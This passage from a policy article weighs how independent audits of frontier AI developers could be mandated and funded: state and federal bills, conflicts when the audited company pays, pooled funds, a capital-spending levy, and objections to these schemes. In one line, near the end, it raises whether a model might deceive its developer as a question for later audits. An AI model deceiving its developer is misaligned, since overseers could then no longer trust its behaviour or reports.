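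The Illinois law will probably create a small market. If eight developers each bought a $2 million audit, auditors would earn $16 million a year, less than the estimated $20 million that METR's staff would cost. But the income would recur, so a firm could use it to hire permanent staff.

The proposed federal FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by independent verification organizations (IVOs) licensed by the Department of Commerce. Congress had not passed it by early December. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so the assessors would have to find standards elsewhere.

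A separate federal draft from June, the Great American AI Act, also proposed checks twice a year. It would have protected IVOs from lawsuits except over willful misconduct. This might attract more firms to the business, but careless IVOs would face less risk of being sued by the people their mistakes harmed.

| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Main requirement | Who has to buy a check? |
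|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed in September; criteria due by May 2027 | The state designates IVOs | Nobody |
| California AB 1405 | Signed in September; registry due by December 2027 | Auditors must register from 2029 | Nobody |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted in May | Pilot with up to five IVOs | Nobody |
| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted in April | A commission studies whether IVOs would be useful | Nobody |
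| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in July | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced in December 2025 | Voluntary license for IVOs | Nobody |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Before Congress | Assessment every six months by licensed IVOs | Very large frontier developers, if it passes |

Even a check every six months would miss many models. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between releases at the leading developers, so an annual audit would coincide with roughly one release in six. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its security and how it makes safety decisions. They would combine periodic audits of things that change slowly with extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident.

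### California's proposals for 2027

California may soon require independent checks too. On November 18, the state published recommendations from its Government Operations Agency, which had consulted four outside experts. Under the recommendations, described in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. The state would set minimum standards and could order a dangerous model shut down.

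The recommendations also include licensing auditors and considering whether the state should assign evaluators to companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. Evaluators assigned by the state wouldn't need developers to invite them back.

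Another recommendation, a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay auditors, could work against the rest. It would reward companies for buying cheaper audits. At a rate of 10%, a company would owe $200,000 on a $2 million audit, but only $50,000 if it found an auditor willing to do the job for $500,000. The money would go to CalCompute, a planned public cloud-computing service, and none of it would pay for maintaining tests or training auditors.

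None of this is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but he doesn't mention mandatory audits in the statement CalMatters quotes.

### Enron, bond ratings and a pollution experiment

SB 813 lets companies pay their examiners, an arrangement with a poor record in finance. Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions of dollars for consulting as well as auditing. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than upset a valuable client.

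Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors. But listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Kalkar and colleagues would apply the ban on other services to IVOs, so an IVO couldn't sell advice to a company and then evaluate it. AIUC helps customers fix gaps before it tests their agents, so it would have to stop doing one or the other to become an IVO under that rule.

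The US government officially designated credit-rating agencies, but that didn't stop banks from shopping among them for favorable ratings before 2008. SB 813 has the same weakness, because a developer can hire the most accommodating IVO on the state's list.

These scandals don't prove that a different payer would have produced better reports, but a study of American bond ratings offers stronger evidence. In the early 1970s, the rating agency Moody's charged bond issuers, while its rival S&P still charged investors. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, found that Moody's tended to rate the same bonds higher. After S&P began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. A higher rating isn't necessarily wrong, but the timing suggests that who paid S&P influenced its judgment.

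The best evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). For about half the factories in the study, the researchers assigned auditors at random and had them paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians rechecked some readings, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories responded by polluting less.

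The experiment changed the choice of auditor, the source of the fee, the amount of checking and the reward for accuracy all at once, so it can't show which change mattered most. Rechecking is also easier with pollution than with AI, because a second technician can measure the same chimney, while two competent evaluators might disagree about whether a company's monitoring of its AI agents is good enough. A fund for AI evaluation would probably have to pay for repeat assessments as well as first ones to get similar results.

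### Who collects, who chooses and who sets the price

Proposals to replace auditee-pays differ in who collects the money, who chooses the evaluator and who sets the price.

| Arrangement | Who pays, and who collects | Who chooses the evaluator | Who sets the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditee-pays, as SB 813 allows | The developer pays the evaluator directly | The developer | The two of them negotiate |
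| Fee modeled on the PCAOB's | Listed companies and brokers pay the PCAOB | Each company still chooses its own auditor | The regulator approves the PCAOB's budget and fees; the company negotiates the audit fee |
| Drug-review fee | Drug companies pay the US drug regulator, the FDA | The FDA's own staff do the review | The FDA, under federal law |
| Compulsory pool | Developers pay a fund administrator | A committee of the fund | Evaluators bid for the work; a public body approves the developers' fees |
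| Voluntary pool | Developers and donors pay a nonprofit | The nonprofit | A formula, such as a share of spending |
| Insurance | Policyholders pay an insurer | The insurer | The insurer and the evaluator negotiate |
| Public money | Taxpayers pay the government | A government agency | The agency's budget or a public tender |

The PCAOB's fee pays for inspecting auditors, not for the audits. A similar fee for AI would leave developers free to choose their auditors, but it would fund a body to catch bad ones. Brundage and colleagues recommend a nonprofit of this kind, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It wouldn't have to inspect every audit. If the body spent $5 million a year and ten developers shared the cost equally, each would pay $500,000.

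Many of these recommendations come from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that led the work by Brundage and colleagues. Miles Brundage founded it after seven years leading policy research at OpenAI. According to The Decoder, AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch in January 2026, out of the $13 million it wanted for a staff of 14. It accepts donations from employees of leading AI companies, while METR refuses them. Because AVERI mainly promotes audits, these donations matter less than they would at an organization that examined the donors' employers, but they would matter more if AVERI began rating auditors.

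Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees to review their clinical trial results. They can't shop for a lenient reviewer, because the FDA is the only one. Under this model, a government would have to hire its own AI evaluators, and its salaries might not compete with those at AI companies. An agency funded by fees could also come under pressure to work as fast as the companies want.

Kalkar and colleagues favor a compulsory pool. A law would make companies pay into it in advance, on a sliding scale based on how much evaluation their models need. An oversight body would decide which organizations qualify as IVOs, and a separately governed administrator would hold the money. Neither the companies nor the IVOs would help govern the administrator.

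When a model needed checking, qualified independent verification organizations (IVOs) would each submit a plan stating the question, the model version, the methods and the evidence they would need. A committee would reject technically inadequate plans before comparing prices. If several bidders remained, it could rotate the work among them. The developer could object to an evaluator by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but it couldn't propose its own choice. The administrator would pay in stages, as the IVO collected its data, handed over evidence that others could inspect and submitted its report. The IVO's fee would not increase for a good result or for finding extra faults.

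The administrator would divide the money among five accounts:

- evaluations;
- a reserve for repeat tests and investigations of incidents;
- shared methods and help for new evaluators;
- public reporting;
- administration.

The reserve would pay for the kind of rechecking used in Gujarat, and neither the developer nor the first evaluator could veto it.

The account for shared methods could cover part of the financing gap. If a $100 million fund put 15% into it, the $15 million would maintain about 65 benchmarks like the insurance example for a year, at $231,000 each. But Kalkar and colleagues propose time-limited grants from this account, so a test could lose its funding when its grant ends. The fund could avoid this by paying for upkeep as long as evaluators use the test. All four researchers belong to organizations that work on AI evaluation, so their field would gain from the fund, though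 this doesn't make its rules less sensible.

Existing funds show why mandatory fees matter. Meta put an initial $130 million into a trust it can't revoke to pay for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. But the board needs further payments to keep operating, and Meta decides whether to make them. The International Accord, which pays for safety work in clothing factories, charges brands on a sliding scale but can collect only from those that sign up.

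Insurers would choose evaluators for their own protection, and Brundage and colleagues think insurer funding deserves particular attention. But it works only for losses that someone will insure, which for now excludes the largest AI disasters. Public money avoids dependence on either developers or insurers, but Kalkar and colleagues reject it as the main source because developers create the risks and profit from the products. Some public money may still help. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, gets money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle manufacturers, and committees independent of those sponsors judge the research.

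### A levy of 0.05%

Koivula and Tlaie propose a voluntary pool with a simple formula. Each leading AI company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, mostly on data centers and computers. If $K$ is that spending, the contribution is

$$F = 0.0005 \times K.$$

A July 2025 estimate put the top companies' capital spending at $19 billion to $100 billion. At that level of spending, the contributions would be $9.5 million to $50 million, roughly what large listed companies pay for their financial audits.

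Those spending figures are more than a year old. Each additional $10 billion of spending would add $5 million to a company's contribution. If spending has doubled since then, it now ranges from $38 billion to $200 billion, and contributions would range from $19 million to $100 million. Today's evaluators need little money by comparison.

| Organization | Approximate yearly amount | Capital spending needed to raise it at 0.05% |
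|---|---|---|
| METR | $20 million, the staff cost estimated earlier | $40 billion |
| Epoch AI | $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving | $45 billion |
| Redwood Research | At least $35 million from Coefficient Giving | $70 billion |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | £60 million, or $78 million at $1.30 to the pound | $156 billion |
| All four | $156 million | $311 billion |

Based on the 2025 figures, the biggest spender's $50 million would cover about a third of the total. If that company now spends $200 billion, its $100 million would cover almost two-thirds. The comparison overstates the cost of evaluation, because all four organizations also do other research.

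A large fund might raise more money than the available evaluators could use. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialist organizations testing frontier models probably had only a few hundred full-time staff. At $400,000 each, 300 people would cost $120 million a year. If ten companies spent an average of $100 billion each, the levy would raise $500 million, more than four times as much. Spending it all at once would mostly raise salaries or pay newcomers for work they weren't yet trained to do. The levy could start at 0.01%, which would raise $100 million, and increase as more evaluators finished training.

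Capital spending is also an awkward basis for a fee. A developer that rents its computers from a cloud company has little capital spending, so it might pay almost nothing while the cloud company paid for both. A company that uses the same data center for AI and ordinary websites would have to decide how much of the cost to count, and counting half of a $100 billion budget would cut its contribution from $50 million to $25 million. A fee on the computing used to train and run models, whether the computers are owned or rented, would be fairer but harder to check.

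### Objections to compulsory audits and pooled fees

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organizations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only to satisfy the law, and that assessors can find it harder to win the cooperation they need to change how a company works. New York's hiring audits support his first point. But voluntary audits also allow a company to do the minimum, or nothing. The California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan thinks strong legal requirements can prevent audits that are only for show.

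In New York City, employers chose their auditors, and the city rarely checked the results. Under the compulsory pool, the fund would choose the auditor, and the oversight body would inspect the most important audits, those that drew credible complaints, and some chosen at random. An IVO whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the work at its own expense. These checks would make a careless audit riskier for the evaluator, but a developer could still cooperate as little as the law allowed. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want "insufficient evidence" to count as a valid finding, so that a company couldn't pass by withholding information.

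Large companies might gain control of the system they pay for. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to convene the pool's first members and provide its initial funding. If one company supplied 40% of a voluntary fund, a threat to leave could influence which risks the fund examined, even if nobody discussed a particular report. A legal duty to pay would remove that threat, but companies could still lobby over the rules. SB 813 requires the state's working groups on IVO criteria to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers' technical knowledge is useful, and publishing each group's members and proposals would help outsiders notice if the criteria favored the companies.

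Evaluators could become too close to the industry even if their money came from a neutral source. Kalkar and colleagues warn that evaluators and developers' staff often share social circles and ideas about which risks matter. A fund that always hired the same three organizations would make this problem worse. Rotating evaluators and the money set aside for new ones are meant to counter it, but rotation also means paying new teams to learn how each company works.

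The cost to small developers depends on how the fee is set. A $2 million audit is trivial for a company that spends $100 billion, but it is 4% of the budget of one that spends $50 million. Brundage and colleagues accept that some small startups might choose not to launch a product rather than undergo an audit. Under a 0.05% levy, the small company would pay at most $25,000, and the large one would in effect pay for most of the small company's audit.

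Illinois and the FRONTIER AI Act avoid the problem by covering only large developers, so they would miss a small company that trained a specialized biology model with dangerous abilities. Brundage and colleagues suggest extra thresholds for particular risks, and regulators who understand the technology and can quickly exempt harmless cases.

Competitors that set up a joint fund also face antitrust risk. If the companies agreed on what to pay evaluators, they could hold fees down, much as employers can hold down wages by agreeing not to compete for workers. They might also share plans for unreleased models. Koivula and Tlaie would reduce this risk by having an independent nonprofit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The nonprofit could collect each company's information separately and keep it from the others. Independent management wouldn't make every agreement lawful,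 though, and a fund created by legislation would face less legal risk.

The hardest objection to answer is that auditors have no agreed standards to audit against. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both California bills partly for this reason, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, arguing that the state was creating its own system while national and international standards were still developing. A company that operates in several states could pay for several audits of the same thing. To limit this, SB 813 directs the agency to accept existing audits that meet its requirements. OpenAI supported both bills, and neither requires it to buy an audit.

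Auditors can do some useful work without a national standard. For example, if a developer's published safety policy promises that only 50 employees can copy its most powerful model, an auditor can check the access records. But developers write these policies themselves, and Brundage and colleagues found that the policies often set a very high bar for what counts as an unacceptable risk and describe safeguards vaguely. A developer could meet such a policy easily and receive a favorable audit report about a dangerous model.

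Kalkar and colleagues propose starting with requirements that evaluators can already check reliably and adding others as researchers validate the methods. Under this approach, Illinois could require audits of security controls and incident reporting in 2028 and leave harder questions, such as whether a model might deceive its developer, until later. The first audits would cover less than the public might expect, so each report would have to state plainly what the auditor had not tested.

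A fund restricted to catastrophic risks at frontier developers would also leave out most organizations that use AI. Kalkar and colleagues want hospitals, schools and employers to join the pool as the market grows, so that the pool could pay for tests of the products they use. Until then, an Illinois hospital that uses a large developer's model to summarize patients' records will have to find and pay its own tester, even if the developer has passed its audit that year.
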